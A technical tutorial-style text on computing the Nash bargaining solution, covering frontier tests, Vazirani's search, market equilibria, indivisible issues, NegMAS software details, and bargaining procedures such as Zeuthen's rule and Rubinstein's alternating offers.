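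One of the two edges of the frontier in example 2 runs from (9, 4) to (0, 10). Along it, A gives up 9 while B gains 6, so α is 1.5 and the equation is y₁ + 1.5y₂ = 15. On this edge y₁/15 ranges from 0 to 0.6, which includes 1/2, so the Nash point is (7.5, 5), with a product of 37.5.

The formula also gives a quick way to check a plot. At the Nash point, y₂/y₁ equals 1/α, so the line from the disagreement point to the Nash point rises as steeply as the edge falls. In example 2, the edge falls by two-thirds of a unit for each unit A gains, and the line from (0, 0) to (7.5, 5) rises at the same rate.

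### When the solution is at a vertex

Sometimes no edge passes the test. Suppose A gives three issues weights of 6, 3 and 1, and B gives them weights of 3, 5 and 2. The ratios of A's weights to B's are 2, 0.6 and 0.5, so A hands over issue 3 first, then issue 2, then issue 1. The vertices are (10, 0), (9, 2), (6, 7) and (0, 10).

| Edge | α | β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) to (9, 2) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.90 to 1 |
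| (9, 2) to (6, 7) | 0.6 | 10.2 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| (6, 7) to (0, 10) | 2 | 20 | 0 to 0.30 |

On the second edge, 1/2 is below the range, so the product keeps rising as A's utility falls to 6. On the third edge, 1/2 is above the range, so the product falls as A gives up more. The Nash point is therefore the vertex between them, (6, 7), where the product is 42. A gets all of issue 1, and B gets all of the other two.

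In general, suppose two edges with exchange rates α₁ and α₂ meet at a vertex where A's gain is a, with α₁ the smaller rate. The vertex is the Nash point when

a/β₂ < 1/2 < a/β₁

Here this means that 1/2 lies between 0.30 and 0.59. The test also explains the weighted solutions at (9, 4) in example 2. The two edges there have β = 15 and β = 10, so the solution stays at (9, 4) as long as A's weight is between 9/15 = 0.6 and 9/10 = 0.9.

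### How a reservation value moves the Nash point

Suppose B in example 2 can get 2 without a deal. The utility set stays the same, but B's gain is now uB − 2, so the edge uA + 1.5uB = 15 becomes y₁ + 1.5y₂ = 12 in terms of gains. The formula gives gains of 6 for A and 4 for B. The Nash point therefore moves from (7.5, 5) to (6, 6), and A keeps two-thirds of issue 1 instead of five-sixths.

B's reservation value rose by 2, but its utility rose by only 1. As long as the Nash point stays on one edge, each extra unit of a party's reservation value raises its utility by half a unit and lowers the other party's utility by that half unit converted at the edge's exchange rate. In example 2 the rate is 1.5, so A lost 1.5 when B gained 1.

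When the Nash point is at a vertex, the same change may not move it. In the three-issue example, the Nash point stays at (6, 7) as B's reservation value rises from 0 to 4. Above 4, A has to give up part of issue 1.

An error in a reservation value can therefore be harmless in one scenario and serious in another. In example 2, the deal at (6, 6) is the Nash point, but an evaluator who overlooked B's alternative would conclude that it gives B one unit too much.

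### A search that needs only linear programs

Sorting fails when the parties cannot divide the issues independently. In the network example, one pair's traffic can block several of the other pair's routes at once, so there is no list of weights to sort. The frontier may also have too many edges to test one by one. Chakrabarty, Devanur and Vazirani note in *Rationality and Strongly Polynomial Solvability of Eisenberg-Gale Markets with Two Agents* that with two pairs of users, the frontier has at most three edges if data can flow both ways along each link. If the links are one-way, the number of frontier edges can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

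Vazirani's 2009 algorithm avoids listing the edges by searching over the exchange rate α. For any fixed α, maximising y₁ + αy₂ is a linear program. A larger α gives more weight to B's gain, so as α increases the best point moves along the frontier from A's end to B's. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose the α halfway between the lowest and highest rates still under consideration, and maximise y₁ + αy₂. The maximum is β.
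2. Among the points that reach β, find the smallest and the largest y₁. If they differ, they are a₁ and a₂, the two ends of an edge, and the facet test applies.
3. If they are equal, the point is a vertex. Two more linear programs find the lowest and highest α at which this vertex is still the best point. These are the exchange rates of the edges on either side, and the vertex test applies.
4. If the test fails because 1/2 is below the range, A's gain is still too large, so α has to rise. If 1/2 is above the range, α has to fall.

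In example 1 the exchange rates run from 1/3 to 3, and the search takes three rounds:

| α | Best point | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | vertex (3, 5) | 1/6 to 3/8 | 1/2 is above, so α is at most 1 |
| 2/3 | vertex (5, 3) | 5/8 to 5/6 | 1/2 is below, so α is at least 1 |
| 1 | edge from (5, 3) to (3, 5) | 3/8 to 5/8 | Nash point at (4, 4) |

The paper's pseudocode for the search, Algorithm 6, contains a misprint in the case of an edge. The printed version raises α whenever 1/2 is below a₂/β, and otherwise lowers it whenever 1/2 is above a₁/β. Those two conditions cover every possibility, so the search could never stop on an edge. In example 1, it would reach the correct edge in the third round and then move on. The rule should be to raise α when 1/2 is below a₁/β and to lower it when 1/2 is above a₂/β. This follows from the paper's facet test and agrees with the version of the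 search that Chakrabarty and colleagues give.

Each round rules out at least about half of the remaining rates, so the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the number of edges grows exponentially.

The search also yields Vazirani's rationality theorem: if a two-party problem has linear constraints and all its data are rational numbers, the Nash point is rational too. The point is either a vertex, where two lines with rational coefficients cross, or has coordinates β/2 and β/(2α). A computer can therefore store the benchmark as exact fractions. An approximate solver might instead return 7.4999998 and 5.0000001 for example 2, so a program that checks whether two agents reached the Nash point would need a tolerance.

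The constraints have to be linear for this to hold. Vazirani gives the example of two players who can have any non-negative utilities whose squares add up to at most 1. If both get 0 when they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives each of them 1/√2, which is irrational.

### Prices and equal budgets

The convex program for the Nash solution also appears in the theory of markets. In a *Fisher market*, buyers with fixed amounts of money buy divisible goods. The prices are in equilibrium when every buyer spends all its money on the goods that give it the most utility per dollar, and the buyers together buy exactly what is for sale. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that the equilibrium allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, with each logarithm multiplied by that buyer's money. As Hosseini and Vazirani point out, this is the Nash program if every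 buyer has one dollar and every reservation value is 0.

The prices come from the conditions for the best deal. As a party gets more of an issue, the logarithm of its utility rises at a rate equal to its weight for that issue divided by its total utility. When two parties split an issue, their rates must be equal, because otherwise moving some of the issue to the party with the higher rate would increase the sum of the logarithms. For the same reason, a party with none of an issue cannot have a higher rate than a party with some. The price of an issue is the rate shared by every party that holds some of it.

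At these prices, a party gets the same utility per dollar from every issue it holds and no more than that from any other issue. Its total spending is the sum of its shares times its weights, divided by its utility. That sum equals its utility, so it spends one dollar.

In example 2, the price of issue 1 is $1.20, whether calculated for A (9/7.5) or B (6/5). Issue 2 costs 4/5, or $0.80. A spends its dollar on five-sixths of issue 1. B spends $0.80 on issue 2 and $0.20 on the rest of issue 1.

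This gives another reason to call the Nash solution fair, because it is what the parties would buy if they had equal budgets. Each could have afforded what the other bought. A would get 2.5 from B's purchases, compared with 7.5 from its own, and B would get 5 from either party's purchases.

Reservation values make the budgets unequal. Vazirani describes a market in which each party has one dollar plus the cost of buying its reservation value at the going prices. If B can get 2 without a deal in example 2, issue 1 costs $1.50 and issue 2 costs $1. B gets 4 utility per dollar, so its reservation value of 2 adds $0.50 to its budget. It spends the resulting $1.50 on issue 2 and a third of issue 1, while A's dollar buys the other two-thirds of issue 1. The argument from equal budgets therefore supports the Nash solution only when failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise, the party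 with the better alternative has a larger budget.

### More than two parties

With three or more parties, the utility set is a solid in three or more dimensions, and the rationality theorem no longer holds. A small example has three parties who divide a budget between two projects. A values only the first project and B only the second, each at 1 per unit of money. C values the first at 2 and the second at 1. If a fraction x of the budget goes to the first project, their utilities are x, 1 − x and 1 + x. The Nash product is

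x(1 − x)(1 + x) = x − x³

It is largest when 3x² = 1, so the first project gets 1/√3 of the budget, or about 57.7%. This share is irrational, although all the data are whole numbers. According to *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences (2023)*, irrational solutions can occur even if every party values each project at either 0 or 1.

The difficulty arises because the parties share the benefits. Money for the first project helps both A and C. Vazirani proved in 2010 that the solution is rational for any number of parties if they instead divide the issues among themselves and each values only its own shares. Suppose we know which parties hold part of which issues. Each party's gain must then equal its weight for any issue it holds multiplied by the reciprocal of that issue's price. If the unknowns are the shares and the reciprocals of the prices, all the conditions are linear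 with rational coefficients, so they have a rational solution.

*Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* identifies another case with rational solutions, where parties need several things in fixed proportions, such as one left shoe for every right shoe.

When the solution is irrational, an evaluator has to approximate it, but can do so as closely as needed. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand. Each party controls part of the budget and, in each round, divides that part among the projects in proportion to the utility it got from each in the previous round. The paper uses a result from the theory of investment portfolios to show that the overall division approaches the Nash solution.

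In the two-project example, each party controls a third of the budget. A always gives its third to the first project, and B to the second. If the budget starts evenly divided, C gets twice as much utility from the first project as from the second, so it gives the first project two-thirds of its money. The first project's share of the whole budget rises from 50% to 55.6%, then to 57.1%, 57.6% and 57.7%.

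### What solvers do in practice

Larger problems need general methods. Hosseini and Vazirani use the *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, which turns the convex program into a series of easier linear problems. At each step, the algorithm replaces each logarithm with its straight-line approximation at the current deal, solves the resulting linear problem, and moves to the best point on the line between the current deal and that problem's solution.

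In a straight-line approximation, the change in the logarithm of a gain is the percentage change in that gain. At each step, the algorithm therefore looks for the deal with the largest sum of percentage changes from the current one.

In example 2, suppose the algorithm starts from the even split at (5, 5). The largest sum of percentage changes is at (9, 4), where A's gain is 80% higher and B's is 20% lower. The product of the gains increases all the way along the line to (9, 4), so the algorithm moves there. From (9, 4), the best target is (0, 10), where A loses 100% and B gains 150%. The product is largest a sixth of the way along that line, at (7.5, 5). No deal has a positive sum of percentage changes from (7.5, 5), so it is the Nash point.

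Most problems take more than two steps, but at each step the largest sum of percentage changes is an upper bound on how much the logarithm of the Nash product can still rise. At (9, 4) this sum was 50%, so the logarithm could rise by at most 0.5. The actual remaining rise was only about 0.04, from the logarithm of 36 to that of 37.5.

Hosseini and Vazirani tested the method on matching markets, such as the assignment of workers to jobs, in which each agent must get one unit of goods in total. It solved problems with up to 20,000 agents in minutes on a PC.

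The main numerical difficulty is that the logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so a small step can change the objective a lot. Hosseini and Vazirani prove lower bounds on what each agent gets in the solution. In markets with n agents, linear utilities and no reservation values, for example, each agent gets at least 1/(2n) of the utility it would get from all the goods. Below such a bound, they replace the logarithm with a straight line. This makes the steps more stable and doesn't change the solution, which never lies below the bound.

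Reservation values make this problem worse, since a gain can be close to zero or negative even when the utility is high. Vazirani reports that this happened in 3G networks once users could set minimum rates. The step-by-step method Qualcomm had built into its chips became unstable because it now had to divide by each user's current gain.

Solvers also differ in how much extra work they need for a more accurate answer. To make the error ten times smaller, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm may need about ten times as many steps. *Time-Efficient Algorithms for Nash-Bargaining-Based Matching Market Models (2021)* analyses a method that adjusts a set of weights in each round, and guaranteeing the same improvement takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The *ellipsoid method*, which repeatedly shrinks a region that contains the solution, needs a fixed amount of extra work for each additional digit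 of accuracy, but it is slow in practice. Two parties with a handful of divisible issues don't need these solvers, because sorting gives the exact answer.

The Nash solution is much faster to compute when items are divisible. *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations (2021)* reports that a general-purpose solver took an average of five minutes to allocate a random set of 50 indivisible items, so 1,000 such problems would have taken about three days. The researchers instead solved the problem as if the items were divisible, then gave each item to the agent with the largest share of it. With two parties, this rounding changes the allocation of at most one item, provided that the ratio of the parties' values is different for every item. The rounded deal is still efficient, but it may not have the largest Nash product among deals that leave every item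 whole.

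## Indivisible issues and non-additive preferences

Most scenarios for testing negotiating agents have finitely many outcomes, like the laptop example. The utility set then consists of separate points, so Nash's assumption that it is convex fails. Some deal still has the largest Nash product, but several deals can tie, and some of the arguments for calling the Nash solution fair no longer work.

### Example 2 in halves

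Suppose A and B in example 2 can give each issue to one party or split it in half, but cannot divide it in any other way. That leaves nine deals. Each cell of the table shows the two utilities, followed by the Nash product:

| A's share of issue 1 | A gets all of issue 2 | A gets half of issue 2 | A gets none of issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | (10, 0): 0 | (9.5, 2): 19 | (9, 4): 36 |
| half | (5.5, 3): 16.5 | (5, 5): 25 | (4.5, 7): 31.5 |
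| none | (1, 6): 6 | (0.5, 8): 4 | (0, 10): 0 |

The Nash solution is now (9, 4), with a product of 36. The polytope's Nash point, (7.5, 5), gave B a sixth of issue 1, which is no longer possible. The solution would be the same if issue 1 alone came in halves.

The percentage test fails at this solution. Moving from (9, 4) to (4.5, 7) cuts A's gain by 50% and raises B's by 75%, yet the product falls to 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875 of its original value. The test and the product give the same result for small moves, but every move between outcomes on a coarse list is large.

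Indivisibility also changes the Pareto frontier. When the issues were divisible, the even split at (5, 5) was inefficient because another deal gave the parties 5.4 and 6.4. Now none of the other eight deals is better for one party without being worse for the other, so the even split is Pareto-optimal, as are six of the others. Two agents can therefore get a perfect efficiency score in a coarse scenario without trading much across issues.

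### Ties and new axioms

In example 1, where the weights are 1, 2 and 3 for A and 3, 2 and 1 for B, indivisible issues lead to a tie. If A gets only issue 3, the utilities are (3, 5). If A gets issues 2 and 3, they are (5, 3). Both deals have a product of 15, and none of the other six has a product above 8.

No rule can satisfy Nash's axioms in this case. The axioms require a rule to pick a single point, and because the set of eight deals is unchanged when A and B swap places, the symmetry axiom requires that point to give them equal utilities, which none of the eight deals does.

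The usual fix is to let the rule pick several deals at once. *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) characterises the Nash solution for collections of problems that include finite ones, extending Mamoru Kaneko's 1980 results. When a rule can pick several deals, symmetry means that swapping the negotiators' payoffs leaves the set of chosen deals unchanged, as it does with (3, 5) and (5, 3). The independence axiom can take Arrow's form: if some of the chosen deals remain when the list shrinks, the rule chooses exactly those.

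Axioms of this kind imply that the rule must maximize the product, even without convexity. The two best deals in the table are (9, 4) and (4.5, 7). A hypothetical third deal at (8.4, 3.75) has the same product as (4.5, 7). Multiplying A's utilities by 5/6 turns the second and third deals into (3.75, 7) and (7, 3.75). These are mirror images, so a rule that has only these two to choose from must choose both. If (9, 4) is also available, the rule cannot choose the third deal, because (9, 4) is better for both parties. It cannot choose (4.5, 7) either, because removing (9, 4) would then leave (4.5, 7) as the only choice, and the rule must choose both mirror images. It must therefore choose (9, 4) alone. The same argument works for any two deals with different products, as long as both parties gain from each.

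In 1996, John Conley and Simon Wilkie proposed another extension, which always gives a single point. Their method is to find the Nash point that lotteries would allow, draw a line to it from the disagreement point, and go as far along the line as the real options permit. This assumes that parties can throw utility away, so any point below and to the left of a deal is also available. In the table, the line towards (7.5, 5) ends at (6, 4), which is the deal at (9, 4) after A has thrown away three units. The method suits a frontier that is continuous but bent inwards, though it makes little sense as a target for agents choosing from a list.

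A more radical option is to ignore the utility numbers and use only each party's ranking of the deals. *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* shows that just two such rules, Unanimity Compromise and Rational Compromise, satisfy a basic set of properties. Using only rankings can lead to a quite different deal. Suppose A and B each go down their ranking of the nine deals, one step at a time, until both have reached the same deal. They stop at the even split, the fifth choice of both, before B reaches the deal at (9, 4), which is A's third choice and B's sixth. The rankings do not show that A's third choice is worth nearly twice as much to it as its fifth.

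### When agents can use lotteries

A lottery over deals can match the polytope solution in expected utility. If A and B sign the deal at (9, 4) with probability 5/6 and the deal at (0, 10) with probability 1/6, A expects 7.5 and B expects 5. In example 1, a coin toss between the tied deals gives each party an expected utility of 4, again matching the polytope solution. However, these lotteries are fair only in advance, since the first leaves A with nothing one time in six.

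Agents can reach such a point only if the protocol lets them offer lotteries. In the usual alternating-offers protocol, each offer is a single outcome, so agents could not agree on (7.5, 5) in the halved example. Using that point as the benchmark would penalize them for reaching (9, 4), the best deal they could have made.

Repeated negotiation can take the place of chance. If A and B negotiate six contracts of this kind, they can settle five at (9, 4) and one at (0, 10), for average utilities of 7.5 and 5. The product of these averages is 37.5, compared with 36 for six deals at (9, 4). An evaluator has to average the utilities before multiplying them to see this improvement, because the average of the six separate products is only 30.

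The NegMAS library can compute the benchmark with or without mixtures of outcomes. According to its release notes, *History*, version 0.16.0 introduced a switch that allows mixtures throughout an evaluation. With the switch on, the Nash point is a pair of utilities with no outcome attached, because there may be no single deal that produces it. The switch is off by default, which is the right choice for agents that negotiate once and cannot choose between deals at random.

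Lotteries also let us state the theory in terms of deals instead of utilities. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restates Nash's axioms this way and recovers his uniqueness result by adding the requirement that the solution not depend on the parties' preferences over deals they cannot make. Nash did not need to state this requirement because his utility set covers only feasible deals.

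### Envy up to one item

Dividing issues and giving the parties equal budgets ensured that neither party would prefer the other's share. Indivisible issues can make this impossible. If both parties want the only item, the one who doesn't get it will envy the other.

Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016) that a weaker guarantee still holds. With additive utilities and reservation values of 0, a deal with the largest product is *envy-free up to one good*, provided that some deal gives every party a positive utility. If one party envies another, there is a single item whose removal from the other's bundle ends the envy. At (9, 4) in example 2, B holds issue 2, which is worth 4 to it, and would rather have issue 1, which is worth 6. Removing issue 1 from A's bundle would end B's envy.

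To prove this for two parties, suppose B would still envy A after the removal of any one item from A's bundle. We then transfer to B the item in that bundle with the lowest ratio of A's value to B's value. Let b be B's utility before the transfer, and let g be the item's value to B. Because the item has the lowest ratio, its share of the bundle's total value is no larger for A than for B. B values the whole bundle at more than b + g, so A loses less than the fraction g/(b + g) of its utility and keeps more than b/(b + g). B's utility rises by a factor of (b + g)/b. Multiplying the two factors gives more than 1, so the transfer raises the product of the utilities, and the original deal did not have the largest product.

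The guarantee depends on the reservation values. Suppose A and B divide ten coins, each worth 1 to both, and without a deal A would get 6 and B nothing. The Nash solution gives A eight coins and B two, so B would envy A until A lost six coins. The guarantee also has no clear meaning for an issue such as a delivery date, which the parties set jointly instead of allocating it to one of them.

### How software finds the Nash point

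For a finite list, software can simply check every deal. NegMAS's guide to its tools describes a two-step routine that first finds the Pareto frontier and then looks for the Nash point on it. In release 0.11.2, the NegMAS source code does this as follows:

1. List every outcome and calculate each party's utility from it.
2. Drop any outcome that gives a party less than its reservation value.
3. Drop any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.
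4. Multiply the gains for each remaining outcome, and keep all those whose product is within 10⁻¹² of the largest.

The tolerance in the last step allows for rounding errors, so the code would return both (3, 5) and (5, 3) in example 1. If several outcomes give exactly the same pair of utilities, the third step keeps only one of them. An evaluator should therefore compare an agreement's utilities with those of the Nash solution, since a different deal may be just as good.

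Finding the Nash point doesn't require the third step. If both parties can gain, a deal that is better for one and no worse for the other always has a larger product, so a single pass through the list is enough. The frontier is still useful for other measures. The NegMAS documentation gives a time of about 0.0003 seconds for a good routine to find it among 500 deals, compared with 0.06 seconds for a routine that compares every pair.

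In release 0.11.2 of *negmas*, if a party's reservation value is below its utility from the worst outcome on the list, the code measures its gains from that worst outcome. This can change the benchmark. Suppose the only deals are (4, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 5), and both parties get 0 if they fail to agree. The products of their gains are 40, 48 and 50, so the Nash solution is (10, 5). The code subtracts 4 from A's utilities and 5 from B's, which leaves products of 0, 6 and 0, and returns (6, 8). Evaluators whose scenarios make every deal better than no deal should check how their version handles this. The library changes often, and pepy.tech's *negmas* page lists a newer release, 0.17.0, from 7 November 2026.

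The outcomes of a continuous issue cannot all be listed, so NegMAS replaces continuous issues with a grid. For example, a price range with five levels and a choice of three grades give 15 outcomes. The grid can shift the Nash point or produce a tie between two points. The true solution in example 2 gives A five-sixths of issue 1. If software allows ten evenly spaced shares of each issue, from 0 to 1, the nearest shares are seven-ninths and eight-ninths. These give (7, 5.33) and (8, 4.67), which tie with a product of 37.33. Seven levels would include five-sixths and give the exact answer, so more levels are not always better. For additive utilities, the polytope method avoids the problem.

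### How the work grows

Listing every deal soon becomes impractical as issues are added. Ten issues with ten options each produce ten billion possible deals. Fifty yes-or-no issues produce about 10¹⁵, and a computer checking a million per second would take about 36 years to go through them.

Software therefore has to limit how many deals it examines. TU Delft's *MultilateralAnalysis*, which documents the part of Genius that calculates the Nash point, lists an "enumeration cutoff", a maximum number of deals to analyse. If a scenario has more deals, the reported Nash point can only be the best of those examined. Baarslag and colleagues also warn that listing and sorting every deal can exhaust a computer's memory.

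Maximising the Nash product with indivisible items is NP-hard, even for two parties with additive utilities, so no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. Suppose A and B assign the same value to each item in a collection. Whatever A does not get goes to B, so the product is largest when their totals are as close as possible. Finding the Nash solution would therefore settle whether the items can be split into two piles of exactly equal value. That question is the *partition problem*, which is NP-complete.

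Despite this result, a table solves the two-party problem if the utilities are additive and the values are whole numbers of moderate size. The algorithm goes through the issues one at a time and, for every total that A could have so far, records the most that B could have alongside it. With 50 items worth up to 100 points each to A, there are at most 5,001 totals, so the algorithm computes about 250,000 table entries instead of checking 10¹⁵ deals. NegMAS gives agents an approximate tool, based on a similar table, that finds deals with a desired utility among more than 10²⁰⁰ outcomes.

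Allowing fractions only adds options, so the largest product over the polytope, where issues are divisible, is an upper limit on the product with indivisible issues. In example 2 the limit is 37.5. An evaluator who had found (9, 4), with a product of 36, would know without checking the other deals that it was within 4% of the best possible.

### When issues interact

A common way to represent synergies, such as the one between a left shoe and a right shoe, is to add terms for combinations of issues. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a party gets the corresponding shoe and 0 otherwise, then

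u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

where w₁₂ is the extra value of having both. It is negative if one item makes the other less useful. With 100 issues there are 4,950 possible pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, draw these preferences as a *utility graph*. Each issue is a node, and a line joins issues that interact. If a few nodes hold the graph together, the search can try every setting of those nodes and then solve each remaining part separately. For yes-or-no issues, the number of combinations to check is

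2ᶜ(2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + … + 2^nₖ)

where c is the number of connecting issues and n₁ to nₖ are the sizes of the parts. Two groups of ten issues joined by a single issue require 4,096 checks instead of 2,097,152. The difficulty lies in choosing the cut. With too few parts, the largest remains too big to search, but more parts require more connecting issues. If most issues interact with most others, no good cut exists.

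Robu and Klein maximise the sum of the parties' utilities, not the product. This is enough to choose the bundle in the case Nash described, where the parties can pay each other and share the largest total profit equally. In one of their examples, the best bundle is worth 13 to the buyer and costs the seller 6. If both parties get 0 without a trade, the Nash price is 9.5, and each gains 3.5.

Without payments, maximizing the sum of utilities can select the wrong deal. Suppose the options are (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). The middle deal has the largest product but the smallest sum. No weighting of the parties fixes this, because the outer deals average (5.5, 5.5), so at least one of them always has a higher weighted sum than (5, 5). Vazirani's search over exchange rates would miss the middle deal for the same reason. A utility graph can still reduce the work, but each part has to return its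 whole Pareto frontier instead of a single best setting, since the best choice in one part depends on what the parties get from the others.

When the graph has no good cut, only heuristic search remains. The simplest search changes one issue at a time and keeps any change that increases the product, but interactions between issues can trap it. Suppose two parties get 2 each if they say no to both of two linked issues, 3 each if they say yes to both, and 1 each otherwise. Starting from two noes, with a product of 4, either single change lowers the product to 1, so the search never finds the deal with a product of 9. *Simulated annealing* can escape such traps because it sometimes accepts a worse deal, with a probability that shrinks over time. *Genetic algorithms* keep a population of deals and combine parts of the better ones.

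Agents in the 2014 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition used both methods to look for offers in scenarios with interacting issues. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* tested the top five agents in 108 further scenarios and measured, among other things, their distance from the Nash outcome. If such a scenario has too many deals to list, the evaluator must also search for the Nash outcome, and the reference point is only the best deal found.

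The product at such a reference point can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it, so the agents may find a deal with a higher product. The evaluator should then make that deal the new reference point and rescore every earlier agreement. If the agents find no better deal, the search may have found the true Nash solution, or the agents and the evaluator may all have missed a better one. Running several searches from different starting points makes a missed deal less likely, but only an exact method or an upper limit on the product can rule it out.

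## Bargaining procedures that lead to the Nash solution

The Nash solution can serve as a standard of fairness for an arbitrator choosing a deal, or as a prediction of the deal that two self-interested parties will reach on their own. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) survey the predictive theory in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* and write that it has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is. If selfish agents end up at the Nash point anyway, an evaluator can't treat reaching it as evidence that they were trying to be fair.

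### Zeuthen's rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published a theory of concessions in 1930, twenty years before Nash's first paper on bargaining. In his theory, each party has made an offer, and one of them has to concede. Zeuthen compared the highest risk of a breakdown each party could accept before conceding became the better choice.

In example 2, suppose A proposes (9, 4) and B proposes (3, 8). A can accept B's offer and get 3 for certain, or hold firm and get either 9 or nothing. A one-third chance of 9 is worth 3, so A should hold firm as long as the probability of a breakdown is below two-thirds. This *risk limit* is what A would lose by accepting B's offer, divided by what it would lose in a breakdown:

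(9 − 3)/9 = 2/3

B's risk limit is (8 − 4)/8, or 1/2. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party with the lower limit concedes, so B has to improve its offer.

The rule always favours the offer with the larger Nash product. Call A's offer a and B's offer b, and suppose that no deal is worth 0 to both. A's risk limit is 1 − uA(b)/uA(a), and B's is 1 − uB(a)/uB(b). B's limit is the lower one when

uA(b)/uA(a) < uB(a)/uB(b)

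Multiplying both sides by uA(a)uB(b) gives

uA(b)uB(b) < uA(a)uB(a)

So B concedes exactly when its own offer has the smaller product. Here the products are 24 for B's offer and 36 for A's.

*Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes a protocol for software agents that fits this rule. Both agents make a proposal in every round. After the first round, each either improves its offer to the other or repeats it. They reach a deal when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for, and the talks fail if neither concedes. An agent that follows Zeuthen's strategy concedes just enough to make the other agent's risk limit the lower one.

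Suppose issue 1 in example 2 comes in twelfths and B gets all of issue 2. From the two offers above, the talks would continue like this:

| A proposes | B proposes | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) | (3, 8) | 0.67 | 0.50 | B |
| (9, 4) | (6.75, 5.5) | 0.25 | 0.27 | A |
| (7.5, 5) | (6.75, 5.5) | 0.10 | 0.09 | B |
| (7.5, 5) | (7.5, 5) | 0 | 0 | agreement |

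Each concession must have a higher Nash product than the other side's offer, so the products rise until they reach the maximum. John Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms and showed that it leads to Nash's solution in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956), as Bishop recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964).

It is not obvious why, under Zeuthen's rule, a party should concede just because its risk limit is lower. If it is sure that the other will concede, it does better by holding firm. Binmore and colleagues note that this stand-off has three Nash equilibria and that Zeuthen's rule picks one of them. Endriss's lecture slides, *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), list the further assumptions Harsanyi used to defend this choice, including that the parties follow identical strategies and that each correctly estimates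 the probability that the other will reject an offer. Two agents from different designers may well meet neither condition.

The strategy also fails when two deals tie for the largest product. In example 1 with indivisible issues, suppose A proposes (5, 3) and B proposes (3, 5). Both risk limits are 0.4, so both agents should concede, and a coin toss then decides between the deals. But if A knows that B will concede, A can repeat its offer and get 5 instead of an average of 4. If both agents repeat their offers, they get nothing. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each concedes with probability three-quarters, so the talks fail one time in sixteen.

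### Nash's demand game

Nash derived the solution a second time in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950; final version 1953), from a model of the negotiation instead of axioms. As in the game of demanding shares of a pie, the parties each make one demand simultaneously, and they get their reservation values if the demands are incompatible. Any efficient deal that leaves neither party worse off than no deal is again an equilibrium.

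Nash narrowed the possibilities by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. A party that demands more gets more if there is a deal, but makes a deal less likely. Suppose again that both parties get 0 without a deal. Raising a demand by 1% then benefits a party unless it lowers the probability of a deal by at least 1%. So in equilibrium, a small percentage increase in either party's demand must lower that probability by the same percentage.

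In example 2, the relevant edge of the frontier is uA + 1.5uB = 15. Suppose the probability of a deal depends on this total and falls smoothly from 1 to 0 just before the total reaches 15. If both parties demand about 6, raising A's demand by 1% adds 0.06 to the total, while raising B's by 1% adds 0.09. B's increase is riskier, so these demands can't be an equilibrium. The risks are equal only when uA = 1.5uB, which holds on the frontier at (7.5, 5). As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of a deal approaches this Nash point. In other equilibria, both parties demand far too much and never agree.

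The game assumes that neither party can revise its demand. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that people can often make such a commitment. A designer can write a fixed demand into an agent's code, but the commitment puts pressure only on an opponent that knows about it.

Nash also considered parties that choose their own threats. Before making demands, each party commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and these threats determine the disagreement point. All equilibria of this larger game lead to the same agreement. In Braithwaite's case, the trumpeter would threaten to play every night because the threat gets him a better deal. This makes sense as a prediction, but critics of threat advantage consider it unfair for a party to gain from its threats.

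### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the alternating-offers protocol without a deadline. Each round of delay multiplies the utility of any deal by a *discount factor* δ, a number slightly below 1, and never agreeing gives each side a utility of 0.

Rubinstein excluded empty threats, meaning threats a party would not want to carry out. For example, A could threaten to reject anything below 9 forever, but if B offers 8.9 and A expects at most 9 a round later, A does better by accepting whenever 9δ is below 8.9. Game theorists call a set of strategies that never relies on such threats a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

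In example 2, let x be what A gets when A makes the offer, and y what B gets when B makes it. If B refuses A's offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δy now. A therefore offers B exactly δy, and by the same reasoning B offers A exactly δx. Both offers are on the edge uA + 1.5uB = 15, so

x + 1.5δy = 15

δx + 1.5y = 15

The solution is x = 15/(1 + δ) and y = 10/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9 and A goes first, A gets 7.89 and B gets 4.74. If B goes first, A gets 7.11 and B gets 5.26. The advantage of going first disappears as δ approaches 1, and A's utility tends to 7.5. (These formulas need δ to be at least two-thirds. Below that, A's offer falls on the other edge of the frontier.)

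A's offer gives the parties x and δy, and B's gives them δx and y, so both offers have the same Nash product, δxy. Two different points on the frontier with the same product lie on opposite sides of the Nash point, where the product is highest, so the offers converge to that point as δ approaches 1.

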